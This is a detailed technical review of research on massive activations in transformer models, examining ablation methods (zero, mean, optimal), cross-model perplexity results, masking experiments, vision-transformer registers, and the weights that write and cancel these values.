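*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses the same split to compare the two interventions. Setting to mean removes only $\delta(x)$. Setting to zero removes $\mu$ as well. The argument then runs as follows:

1. **The values vary little.** This shows that $\delta(x)$ is small next to $\mu$. It describes the activations but doesn't show what later layers do with them.
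2. **Setting them to their mean does no harm.** The model can do without $\delta(x)$. This is stronger evidence than the small spread, because it would hold even if $\delta(x)$ were large. It doesn't show whether the model needs $\mu$, which is still there.
3. **Setting them to zero ruins the model.** Of the results so far, only this one bears on whether $\mu$ is needed.
4. **Zeroing median-sized activations does no harm.** The damage is specific to the massive activations, or at least to changes of that size.
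5. **Conclusion.** The model relies on a value that is effectively the same for every input and has no parameter of its own, so the value acts as an implicit bias term.

The mean test replaces a component's output with its mean. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that this deletes information that varies across inputs and preserves whatever is constant. On its own, the test therefore can't distinguish a constant that the model relies on from one that no later layer uses. Researchers often use it to measure importance, concluding that a component doesn't matter for the task if performance holds up. By that standard, massive activations would wrongly look useless.

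Mingjie Sun et al. also use the bias reading to suggest why the values appear where they do. Every later token can access a constant at the first token, and overwriting a delimiter loses little meaning. The first few layers may also have to pass a token's meaning to other positions before its hidden state can hold the constant. They present these as possible explanations, which the interventions do not test.

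### Values that depend on the text

A linear layer adds $b$ to every input. LLaMA2-7B has its second pair of massive activations only when the text contains a period or a newline, and the causal mask hides that pair from all tokens before the delimiter. Strictly speaking, then, the second pair is not a constant. If $S(x)$ is the set of spike tokens in text $x$, and $\mu_{t,c}$ is the usual value at spike token $t$ in spike channel $c$, then

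$$h_{t,c} \approx \mu_{t,c} \quad \text{for } t \in S(x).$$

The mean test fixes the sizes of the values, but the model still determines $S(x)$. The test therefore removes any information in the values' sizes, but not in where they occur. For example, a value at the first period could mark the end of the first sentence for later tokens. If the model used that information, the mean test wouldn't reveal it.

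LLaMA2-13B doesn't have this problem because its massive activations are always on the first token, and it gave the same results, so the case for a bias term doesn't depend on the delimiters. For LLaMA2-7B, the problem is small in long texts, where a period or newline usually comes early and every later token can attend to both spike tokens. But the experiment zeroed all four values together, so it doesn't show whether the model relies on the pair at the delimiter, the pair at the first token, or both.

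Owen and colleagues found that the values also differ greatly in scale between the first token and later ones, so they used a separate mean for each group in their version of the test. They say the original test relied on token positions from one particular sentence, whereas they located the massive activations in each sample. If so, the original mean test is more reliable for the first token, whose position never changes, than for the delimiter.

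The difference in size between the two tokens' values may not matter much. In the 7B model, the four values have magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the larger two belong to one token and the smaller two to the other, one token's values are a little over three times the other's, but the ratio between the two channels is nearly the same at both tokens (1.69 and 1.68). RMSNorm divides out the overall size, so the next block receives almost the same input from either token.

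Shangwen Sun et al. confirmed this in LLaMA2-7B using cosine similarity. The hidden states of different spike tokens vary before the massive activations appear, but afterwards they point in nearly the same direction, with similarities close to 1. The direction of a spike token's hidden state is thus more constant than the individual numbers in it. They therefore describe the near-constant hidden states, not just the large values in them, as "implicit parameters" of the model.

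The mean test also does not show that a constant is best for a model at these tokens. It compares the usual values with their average, which is very similar, so a model may lose nothing when its massive activations are held fixed and still gain from more flexible ones. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds that the hidden state of the spike token stays largely the same across layers, and treats this as a limitation because it gives the attention blocks less varied input. It proposes a method that makes this hidden state less rigid, and reports better results in instruction following and mathematical reasoning.

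### What zeroing breaks

The claim that the model needs these constants depends on the zero test, and zero is a questionable replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for an activation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that all components read from and write to the same residual stream. Zeroing even an irrelevant component can therefore give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive.

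Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a value can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used, while spoofing misleads those layers, either by making the input look like a different one or by creating a combination of values that never occurred in training. Replacing a value with any constant deletes the same information, so if one constant does more damage than another, the difference must come from spoofing.

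To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component with whichever constant gives the lowest average loss:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L(x; a)\right]$$

Here $L(x; a)$ is the loss on input $x$ when the component is set to $a$. By definition, $a^*$ does no more damage than zero or the mean. Li and Janson tested the components of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model has to supply the right name. For the median component, the best constant $a^*$ did 11.1% as much damage as zero, so most of the damage from zeroing was spoofing.

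For the massive activations of LLaMA2-13B, the share must be close to 100%. The model's average loss on WikiText, the logarithm of its perplexity, is 1.59. It stays at 1.59 when these activations are set to their mean and rises to 8.65 when they are set to zero. The mean is also a constant, so using it deletes as much information about the input as using zero does, but without raising the loss. By Li and Janson's measure, these activations have almost no importance.

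This result doesn't refute the bias claim. The $b$ of a linear layer would also score zero because it carries no information about the input, yet removing it can ruin a network. The result does mean that the damage from removing the constant is a poor guide to how much the constant contributes when present.

Zeroing may do so much damage partly because of RMSNorm. Without the massive activations, its denominator shrinks, and the token's other channels come out more than a hundred times larger than usual, assuming typical magnitudes of 2,000 for a massive activation and 0.2 for the other channels. Zeroing two numbers in LLaMA2-13B therefore changes all 5,120 channels that the next block receives at the first token. The model loses a constant, and its later layers receive the token's own content at a strength that almost never occurred in training.

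An intervention in *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* is consistent with this. When massive activations were entirely suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector could bring attention sinks back. If the missing constant were the whole problem, it would be odd for removing another part of the token to help. Perhaps some of the disruption comes from the token's enlarged content, which other tokens receive through its value vector. But this result concerns attention sinks, and perplexity might not recover with them.

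One could separate the two effects by zeroing the spike channels after RMSNorm computes its usual denominator. This would remove the constant while keeping the other channels at their normal size. Timkey and van Schijndel ran a similar test on GPT-2 that did little harm, but they tested only the final layer, which gives little evidence about removing the values at layer 2 or 4.

Even a clean version of the zero test would show only that a trained model relies on the constant, not that the constant does anything useful. In a hypothetical model, layer 2 could always write 2,000 into a channel and layer 3 could always subtract 2,000 before any other layer reads it. Setting the channel to its mean after layer 2 would do no harm, but setting it to zero would leave −2,000 after layer 3 and could ruin the model. These results would look just like those for LLaMA2, even though the model would work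 equally well if neither layer wrote to the channel.

Whether language models need massive activations at all therefore has to be tested through training. Shangwen Sun et al. trained models with far smaller peak activations without increasing perplexity, and OLMo-2-7B works without massive activations. Some models that have them barely depend on them. Owen and colleagues found that setting them to zero hardly affects the perplexity of Phi-4.

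## Repeating the test on other models and with other interventions

Other models behave like Phi-4. Owen and colleagues ran the zero test and the mean test on 17 models that have massive activations. In eight of them, zeroing the values raised perplexity on WikiText by at most 11%. In six others, it ruined the model, as in the original experiment on LLaMA2.

They followed the original method and changed the hidden state only once, where massive activations first appear. The table gives their WikiText perplexities with and without a BOS token. Rows are sorted by the ratio of perplexity with zeroing to perplexity without it, both measured with the BOS token present. "None" means that the model had no massive activations to change.

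| Model | With BOS: unmodified | Set to zero | Set to mean | Without BOS: unmodified | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 | 311,000,000 | none | none |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 | 5.00 | 1,800,000 | 4.98 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 | 7.28 | 22,145 | 7.29 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 | 7.10 | 9,014 | 7.10 |
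| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 | 5.12 | 8,115 | 5.12 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 | 9.07 | 7,365 | 9.09 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 | 6.90 | 8.47 | 267 | 9.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 | 57.14 | none | none |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 | 10.88 | 117 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 | 122.60 | none | none |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 5.29 | 4.87 |
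| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 | 9.79 | 11.67 | 11.72 | 11.65 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 | 6.06 | 6.18 | 6.05 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 | 14.35 | 15.87 | 14.91 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 | 30.22 | 30.21 | 30.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.97 | 10.98 | 10.97 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 | 64.40 | 62.13 | 62.26 | 61.94 |

Owen and colleagues call massive activations "detrimental" in the models that break. The word is confusing because they mean that removing the activations does harm, not that the activations themselves do.

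In the table, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B do far worse after zeroing than uniform guessing, which would give a perplexity of about 256,000 even with Gemma's large vocabulary. They must therefore be giving high probabilities to wrong tokens. Missing information alone would not normally cause this, so the result fits the idea that zeroing distorts what the later layers compute as well as removing a constant they rely on. For the same reason, these perplexities aren't a good measure of how much each model depends on the massive activations. Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B are both broken after zeroing, even though Mistral-7B's perplexity is about 3,000 times that of LLaMA2-7B.

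Phi-2's result deserves less weight than the others because further damage is easy to miss in a model that already predicts badly. Before any modification, Phi-2's perplexity is 64, twice that of GPT-2, a much smaller model. This is possibly because Owen and colleagues used texts of 4,096 tokens, while Phi-2 was designed for 2,048.

Testing on a single dataset can also understate an effect. With a BOS token, zeroing raises Gemma-3-1B's perplexity by only 4% on WikiText and C4, but by 27% on PG-19, a collection of old books.

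### The mean test with and without a BOS token

Setting the values to their mean looks harmless in every row with a BOS token, but this result is partly guaranteed. The activations on the BOS token never vary, so the intervention can only change massive activations on later tokens.

The runs without a BOS token are therefore the harder test. Fourteen models still have massive activations in these runs, and in 12 of them, replacing the activations with their mean raises perplexity by at most 1.5% on each of the three text collections. This extends the original LLaMA2 result to several other model families.

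The exceptions are Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, where setting the massive activations to their mean raises perplexity by 2.5 to 7.5%. For the 12B model on C4, perplexity rises from 24.91 to 26.75 when they are set to their mean and to 27.92 when they are set to zero. The increase with the mean is about 60% of the increase with zero, so in this setting the activations do not behave like a fixed bias.

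The method may partly explain this result. Owen and colleagues used one mean for the first token and one for all later tokens, but these two Gemma models have massive activations on ordinary content words as well as on delimiters. If the usual value differs from word to word, a shared mean fits none of them well. Using a separate mean for each kind of token would show whether each kind has its own constant value.

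### What separates the models that break from those that don't

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models zeroing will break. They describe one weak pattern, in which zeroing tends to do more harm if the largest activation rises sharply in the first few layers, stays nearly constant through the middle and falls sharply at the end.

LLaMA2-7B has this shape, and zeroing its massive activations ruins the model. In Falcon-7B, the rise and fall are also extreme but slightly more gradual, and zeroing raises perplexity tenfold. In Falcon-2-11B, the activation increases in several steps in the intermediate layers, and zeroing raises perplexity by only 8%. Phi-2 and OPT, whose values build up over many layers, also fit the pattern. Gemma-7B does not, because its largest activation jumps at the last layer but zeroing is still catastrophic.

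The Gemma-3 models are another difficulty. Their activations keep growing through much of the network in all three sizes, but zeroing them multiplies perplexity by 25 in the 4B model and hardly changes it in the 1B and 12B models. Size doesn't explain this, since the 4B model is the middle one.

Whether the feed-forward block has a gate also only partly predicts how much zeroing affects a model. Among the five models without a gate, zeroing has little effect on GPT-2, OPT-6.7B, Phi-2 and Falcon-2-11B, but it does affect Falcon-7B. It also has little effect on Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, which have gates.

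The earlier research note from Conjecture reports that zeroing the outlier channels of GPT-2 small has a large effect on the loss, which seems to conflict with Owen and colleagues' finding of almost no effect in GPT-2. But zeroing a channel changes its value at every token, whereas Owen and colleagues changed only the massive activations, and only at one layer. GPT-2 may depend on those channels at ordinary tokens, or the massive activations may reappear in later layers.

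### When several layers write the value

Zeroing an activation removes what earlier layers have written, but it doesn't stop later layers from writing more. Suppose $m$ blocks write the amounts $w_1, \dots, w_m$ into a spike channel at the first token. If one zeroes the channel just after the first of these blocks, the value at the end of the build-up changes as follows:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \quad\longrightarrow\quad a' = \sum_{i=2}^{m} w_i'$$

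The amounts $w_i'$ may differ from $w_i$ because the later blocks now receive a changed hidden state. If $m = 1$, none of the value is restored. LLaMA2-7B is close to this case, since one layer writes nearly the whole value.

When $m > 1$, zeroing the spike after the first block may change little. In a made-up example, three blocks write 500, 700 and 800 into one of 4,096 channels, and the other channels have magnitude 0.2. Zeroing after the first block leaves a final value of 1,500 instead of 2,000, provided that the other two blocks write as much as before. After RMSNorm, the spike channel is about 64 in both cases, and each of the others is 0.009 instead of 0.006. From the third block on, the model receives almost the same input as without the intervention, and only the layers between the first and third blocks are affected.

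This could explain why zeroing does so little in Falcon-2-11B, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2. This explanation is an inference, since Owen and colleagues did not trace the values after zeroing them. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the values in Gemma-3-4B keep growing with depth and zeroing them still does serious damage.

A related experiment supports the first part of the argument. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) intervenes at the source of the values by removing what the feed-forward block adds to the BOS token in the layers where massive activations emerge. It then measures compression, the extent to which a few directions dominate the hidden states, with lower entropy indicating more compression. In Llama-3-8B, removing the contribution of a single layer kept the entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, compared with 0.02 bits without the intervention.

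Pythia-410m and Qwen2-7B develop their massive activations in more than one stage. Removing a single stage only partly reduced compression, while removing all of them eliminated it. A test at one layer would have understated the effect of massive activations on compression. It is not yet known whether such a test also understates their effect on perplexity in the models that Owen and colleagues tested.

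*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports high activation magnitudes in several of GPT-2's early and late layers, which is a reason to suspect it in that model. One could check by zeroing the spike channels after every layer, starting where the spikes first appear, and comparing the damage with that from zeroing them after a single layer.

Zeroing the channel could also create a new massive activation in the late layers. Shangwen Sun et al. found that step-down blocks remove massive activations by writing values of the opposite sign. If such a block still writes −2,000 after the channel is zeroed, that value remains near the end of the network. The block may well not do this, because its input is very different once the spike is gone, but the only way to find out is to plot the channel after the intervention.

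Finding the layer where the values first appear takes some care. Oh and colleagues place it at layer 2 in Llama-3-8B, whereas *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* lists layer 6 for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version. If the values already exist at layer 2, four layers could use them before they are zeroed at layer 6.

### Scaling the value up and down

Setting an activation to zero or to its mean tests only two values. One can also scale it slightly and see in which direction the model's output changes.

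In GPT-2 small, the largest massive activation is in channel 447 of the BOS token. Scaling it up by a step of 0.1, between normalisation and the attention block, increases attention from later tokens to the BOS token. On a short test sentence, this happens in 99.9% of the combinations of head and token from layer 4 to layer 11. Scaling the activation down has the opposite effect. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B show the same trend.

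Scaling the massive activation after normalisation leaves the token's other channels unchanged, so the change in attention must come from the massive activation itself. Shrinking it before normalisation would also enlarge the other channels, as zeroing does, and in GPT-2 it would shift the mean that LayerNorm subtracts. The zero test therefore cannot separate the effect of the massive activation from these side effects.

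The experiment is narrower than the zero test in other ways. It uses very little text and measures attention, not the quality of the predictions. A small step also shows only how the model responds near the usual value, not whether perplexity would rise steadily as the value approaches zero or stay flat for a while and then explode.

### Masking part of the spike token

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), the researchers behind *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, wanted to weaken the influence of the spike token without removing it. Their method for making its vector less rigid, WeMask, works as follows:

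1. Find the layer where massive activations emerge, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, the model they mainly used.
2. In each later layer, rank the channels by the size of the learned gain in the RMSNorm before the attention block.
3. Choose a mask rate, for example 0.1, and select that share of the channels, starting with the largest gains.
4. Set the selected channels of the spike token to zero in the input to the attention block.

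They tested this on a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with five question sets, covering general knowledge, physical common sense, school science, mathematics and multi-step yes/no questions. They applied the mask only when running the finished model in one version, and also during fine-tuning in the other.

| Mask rate | Mean accuracy, mask only at inference | Mean accuracy, mask also in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
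| No mask | 64.43% | – |
| 0.1 | 64.91% | 64.92% |
| 0.3 | 64.88% | 64.73% |
| 0.5 | 64.74% | 64.76% |
| 0.7 | 64.63% | 64.88% |
| 1.0 | 37.89% | 62.24% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that moderately weakening the attention sink improves a model, while removing it completely does harm. The evidence for this harm is strong in a model that has not adapted to the mask. At a masking rate of 1.0, accuracy on four of the five question sets falls roughly to chance. But this mask sets every channel of the token to zero, so it removes far more than the massive activations.

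The evidence for an improvement is weak. The largest average gain is half a percentage point, and on the harder mathematics problems the differences are mostly within the spread between runs. At a rate of 0.3, for instance, accuracy on questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition, rises from 5.9 ± 2.6% to 7.6 ± 2.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking without retraining slightly lowers the score on all five question sets tested. In Qwen3-8B, it raises three scores, lowers one and leaves one unchanged.

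One clearer gain is on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. After safety fine-tuning, a mask rate of 0.7 raised the score from 66.2% to 74.0%. This gain is much larger than the variation between runs, but it isn't evidence that the model improved at anything else.

It is also doubtful whether WeMask attenuates the massive activations at all. Shi and colleagues compared it with two other ways of choosing the channels:

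| Channels masked in Qwen3-4B | Physical common sense (PIQA) | School science (ARC-Challenge) | Yes/no questions (StrategyQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.30% | 86.69% | 65.15% |
| Largest RMSNorm gains (WeMask) | 81.03% | 87.54% | 64.63% |
| Random | 56.02% | 57.52% | 53.67% |
| Largest activations | 49.24% | 29.10% | 51.14% |

Masking the largest activations, which include the massive ones, reduces the model to guessing. This is the closest of the three to the zero test, and it has the same result. If WeMask also removed the spike channels, it should do similar damage, so it probably spares at least the most important of them and removes other parts of the token's vector. If this inference from the scores is right, the experiment provides little evidence about whether smaller massive activations would be better.

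The table also differs slightly from the main results, giving the same model a StrategyQA score without a mask of 65.15% rather than 64.15%. WeMask's score is between the two, so it improves on the baseline only if the lower figure is correct.

A more informative result than the small gains comes from Shi and colleagues' fine-tuning of the model with every channel of the spike token masked. It reached 62.24%, only about two points below normal. Most of the collapse at a rate of 1.0 therefore happened because the model had come to rely on those channels, which it can learn to do without. The remaining gap may be permanent, or it may shrink with more training.

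The number of masked layers also matters. For the five question sets, the mask covered every layer after emergence. For mathematics, Shi and colleagues applied it at inference only in the first layer with massive activations. Even a full mask left accuracy on grade-school problems nearly unchanged (20.9% compared with 20.3%), although accuracy on harder problems fell from 43.0% to 38.3%. The comparison isn't clean because the tasks differ, but it again suggests that a test at one layer can show a much smaller effect than a test at many.

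### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Many of them have massive activations in fixed channels, but the patches that carry them change from image to image. Mingjie Sun et al. repeated their two interventions on the large version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They intervened on the two largest activations at layer 13, where massive activations first appear. Setting them to zero significantly lowered classification accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, but setting them to their mean made almost no difference. The original result therefore also holds in a model that has no causal mask and whose massive activations aren't tied to the first token.

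Some vision transformers have register tokens, extra learned tokens that belong to no image patch. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, massive activations appear in only one of the four registers. Mingjie Sun et al. replaced all registers in the output of every layer with their means over 10,000 images. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four sizes of DINOv2 and not at all in three sizes of another model, MAE. This test is stronger than setting single activations to their mean because it fixes each register's entire vector at every layer. The result supports the view that registers supply constants and is evidence against the earlier idea that they gather information about the image.

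*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) compares four replacements for register values at every layer: zero, the mean, random noise with the usual mean and variance, and the register values from another image. Zeroing made attention patterns drift further from normal with each layer, while the mean preserved them. The paper attributes the damage from zeroing to the network receiving unfamiliar inputs, not to it needing what the registers contain. Swapping in values from another image is a particularly useful control because the network produces those values itself.

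Removing massive activations can also cause new ones to appear elsewhere. In CLIP, two or three tokens per image carry massive activations. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, masked these tokens starting at layer 9, while the values were still forming. Another token then developed massive activations and attracted the attention. When they masked that token too, another replaced it, and the replacements appeared in a roughly fixed order.

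Masking the massive tokens in the final layers produced no substitutes and improved image retrieval. When Lu and colleagues replaced these tokens with nearby ordinary ones, the share of COCO captions for which CLIP ranked the right image first rose from 35.3% to 37.5%. They attribute this to the massive tokens drawing attention away from informative patches just as the model assembles its summary of the image.

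Substitution of this kind is less likely in the zero test on language models. That test changes the values after the layer that writes them, so another token can take over only if a later layer also writes massive activations. In models where several layers write them, substitution is one more way for the values to return. Because the location of the large values is flexible, researchers can also add an untrained register to a trained vision transformer to hold them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that models with this register keep their ImageNet accuracy and do slightly better at segmentation and depth estimation.

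### Checklist for judging an ablation result

An ablation is any experiment that removes or replaces part of a model to see what happens. For a claim that massive activations are necessary, harmless or harmful, the following points are worth checking:

1. Find out exactly which numbers changed. Zeroing one activation, a channel at all tokens, and a token's whole vector are different experiments.
2. Look for a plot of the largest activations in all later layers, at all tokens. Without one, a harmless result may only mean that the values came back or moved to another token.
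3. Check what replaced the values. For ordinary activations the choice often matters little: *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations of 0.99 or higher between the effects of zero and of the mean in five model families, whose units average close to zero. In GPT-2, where many averages are not zero, the correlation was only 0.54. Massive activations have means in the hundreds or thousands, so a result from zeroing alone is weak evidence.
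4. Prefer results that hold for several replacements. Besides zero and the mean, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists values from another input, the constant with the lowest loss, and random noise.
5. If the replacement is a mean, check which texts and token positions went into it. A mean over unlike tokens can do damage even if each kind of token has a constant value.
6. Check whether the input began with a BOS token. With one, the mean test is automatic at the first position. Without one, some models are already broken before the intervention.
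7. Compare the damage with that from an equally large change elsewhere. Zeroing a few median-sized activations is too small a change to serve as a control.
8. Look at more than one text collection and at some tasks. Once perplexity exceeds the size of the vocabulary, ignore differences between models.
9. Treat a gain of less than a percentage point as unproven until it recurs in a second model.
10. Ask whether the model had a chance to adapt. An ablation of a finished model shows what that model relies on. Only training with the change in place shows whether a model could do without it.

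## Tracing which weights write them, and why on these tokens

Ablations change massive activations that already exist, so explaining where the values come from requires examining the weights. In most models, one or two early blocks write nearly the whole value. Shangwen Sun et al. call these step-up blocks. The late blocks that remove the value are called step-down blocks.

### Finding the step-up block

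Since every block adds its output to the hidden state, a sudden jump must show up in the output of a single block. The search works like this:

1. Run the model on some text and save two things for every block: its own output and the hidden state after adding that output.
2. For each of them, plot the three largest magnitudes against depth.
3. Look for an early block whose output is about as large as the hidden state right after it. This is the step-up block.
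4. Look near the end for outputs of the same size and the opposite sign. These come from the step-down blocks.

Oh and colleagues traced the value further inside layer 2 of Llama-3-8B, using the BOS token. Only the output of the feed-forward block had massive values; the layer's input, the attention block's output and the normalised vectors did not. A few of the feed-forward block's internal units, the entries of the expanded vector that $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ multiplies, already had extreme values, so the amplification starts in $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$.

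The next table gives the positions that Shangwen Sun et al. report. Odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks. Oh and colleagues found the same step-up block in Llama-3-8B.

| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Llama-3-8B | 64 | 4 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
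| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

All the step-up blocks are feed-forward blocks, but several step-down blocks are attention blocks. In Qwen3-14B, the last layer's attention block cancels the massive activations by itself. An account of how feed-forward blocks write these activations therefore doesn't fully explain how models remove them.

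The cancellation has to be fairly accurate. If a step-down block leaves 1% of a value of 2,000, the remaining 20 is still a hundred times the median magnitude in the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B. This may be why some models spread the cancellation over two to four blocks. A likely reason for cancelling the spike is that the model still has to predict the second token from the first token's hidden state, and the final RMSNorm would otherwise shrink everything specific to that first token to almost nothing.

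Step-down blocks may also explain why Shi and colleagues found massive activations appearing again on the first token in the last two layers, an observation they leave open. In Qwen3-8B, a close relative of the model they mainly studied, those two layers contain step-down blocks 70 and 72. A block that writes −2,000 has an output as large in magnitude as one that writes 2,000, so the apparent second emergence may be these blocks cancelling the original activation.

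### Papers number the same block differently

Papers differ in how they number the block that writes the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. Shangwen Sun et al. call it block 4, and Oh and colleagues call it layer 2. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call it block 1 because they use "block" for a whole layer and count from zero. Sun et al. count two blocks per layer, starting from one, so block $2\ell$ is the feed-forward block of layer $\ell$.

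After conversion, most results agree. For example, Shi and colleagues list layer 7, which contains block 14, as the "massive emergence layer" of Qwen3-8B. The exception is the Llama 3 family, where Shi and colleagues give layer 6 or 7 but Oh and colleagues give layer 2.

Other evidence favours layer 2. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) show that the BOS token's norm in Llama-3.1-8B itself is already far above that of the other tokens after the second layer. Mao and colleagues also find the writing block in layer 2 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. Counting layers differently can't explain the disagreement, since Shi and colleagues agree with the other papers on Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B.

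### What RMSNorm contributes

Shi and colleagues argue that the RMSNorm in front of the step-up feed-forward block helps to produce the spike. In Qwen3-4B, they measured the length of this RMSNorm's output vector in every layer. The first token's vector is about as long as those of other tokens up to layer 6, but much longer at layer 7.

RMSNorm gives every token's vector the same length before it applies its learned gains, so any difference in length afterward must come from the gains. A vector comes out long if its large values are in channels with large gains. Shi and colleagues checked this by computing the share of each token's squared length that falls on the channels with the largest gains. At layer 7, the first token's share clearly exceeds the average for the other tokens.

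They then removed each component of layer 7 in turn. Without the RMSNorm, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, it still appeared in the intermediate layers but gradually vanished in deeper ones. They conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the massive activation, and that RMSNorm controls its size.

The result without the feed-forward block doesn't fit this conclusion very well. If the value still appears, some other block must be able to write it, and a value doesn't need to be sustained once it is in the hidden state. More likely, a neighbouring block partly took over, and later blocks then subtracted what it had written. The effect of the gains is easier to accept, because a gain multiplies the weights that read from its channel.

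### The quadratic form

Shangwen Sun et al. explain the step-up block of LLaMA2-7B with a short derivation. Write $g_i$ and $u_i$ for row $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$, with the RMSNorm gains multiplied into them, and $D_{ki}$ for the entry of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ that connects unit $i$ to output channel $k$. The normalised input $\tilde h$ then has length exactly $\sqrt d$, and the output in channel $k$ is

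$$F_k(\tilde h) = \sum_i D_{ki}\;\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i^\top \tilde h)\,(u_i^\top \tilde h).$$

The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$ turns 5 into 4.97 but −5 into −0.03. On 1,024 sentences from C4, Shangwen Sun et al. found that SiLU left the gate vectors of spike tokens almost unchanged in both direction and length. For these tokens, one can therefore replace $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)$ with $x$:

$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i^\top \tilde h)(u_i^\top \tilde h) = \tilde h^\top U_k \tilde h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top.$$

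This is a quadratic form, an expression in which every term multiplies two coordinates of the input. Transposing $U_k$ doesn't change the result, so one can use the symmetric matrix $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$ instead. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular unit eigenvectors $s_j$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, which gives

$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \tilde h^\top S_k \tilde h = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(s_j^\top \tilde h)^2.$$

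In an ordinary channel of LLaMA2-7B, no eigenvalue stands out. In a spike channel, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, and its eigenvector $s_\star$ is nearly the same in every spike channel. If $\lambda_k$ is that eigenvalue and $\theta$ the angle between $s_\star$ and the input, then

$$F_k(\tilde h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s_\star^\top \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta.$$

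The last step holds because $\tilde h$ has length $\sqrt d$ and $s_\star$ has length 1. The paper prints the final line as $\lambda_\star\sqrt{d}\cos(s_\star,\tilde h)$, without the squares, which must be a slip because the line before it is squared. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 channels, so a perfectly aligned input gives $4{,}096\,\lambda_k$ by the correct formula but only $64\,\lambda_k$ by the printed one. By the correct formula, an input in a random direction gives about $\lambda_k$ on average.

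The formula accounts for most of what is odd about massive activations:

- Only a few channels spike, because only a few have a dominant eigenvalue.
- They spike together, because they share the direction $s_\star$.
- Their ratios are fixed. Dividing $F_k$ by $F_l$ leaves $\lambda_k/\lambda_l$, whatever the angle. This fits the ratio of about 1.7 at both spike tokens of LLaMA2-7B.
- Few tokens spike, because the square punishes poor alignment. A cosine of 0.9 gives about $3{,}300\,\lambda_k$, but a cosine of 0.1 gives only $41\,\lambda_k$.

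The weights also suggest why the eigenvector is shared. Shangwen Sun et al. found unusually large entries $D_{ki}$ for certain units $i$, whose rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ are nearly parallel. For a single unit, the symmetric matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues:

$$\lambda_{\pm} = \tfrac12 D_{ki}\left(g_i^\top u_i \pm \lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert u_i\rVert\right).$$

These eigenvalues are equal in size and opposite in sign if the two rows are perpendicular. If the rows are parallel, one eigenvalue is zero, and the other's eigenvector points along the rows. The same unit feeds every output channel, so all channels share the same eigenvector and have eigenvalues proportional to $D_{ki}$. The pattern of a massive activation across channels is therefore column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. Yu and colleagues (2024) had already linked massive activations to strongly aligned weights of this kind, which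 they call "super weights".

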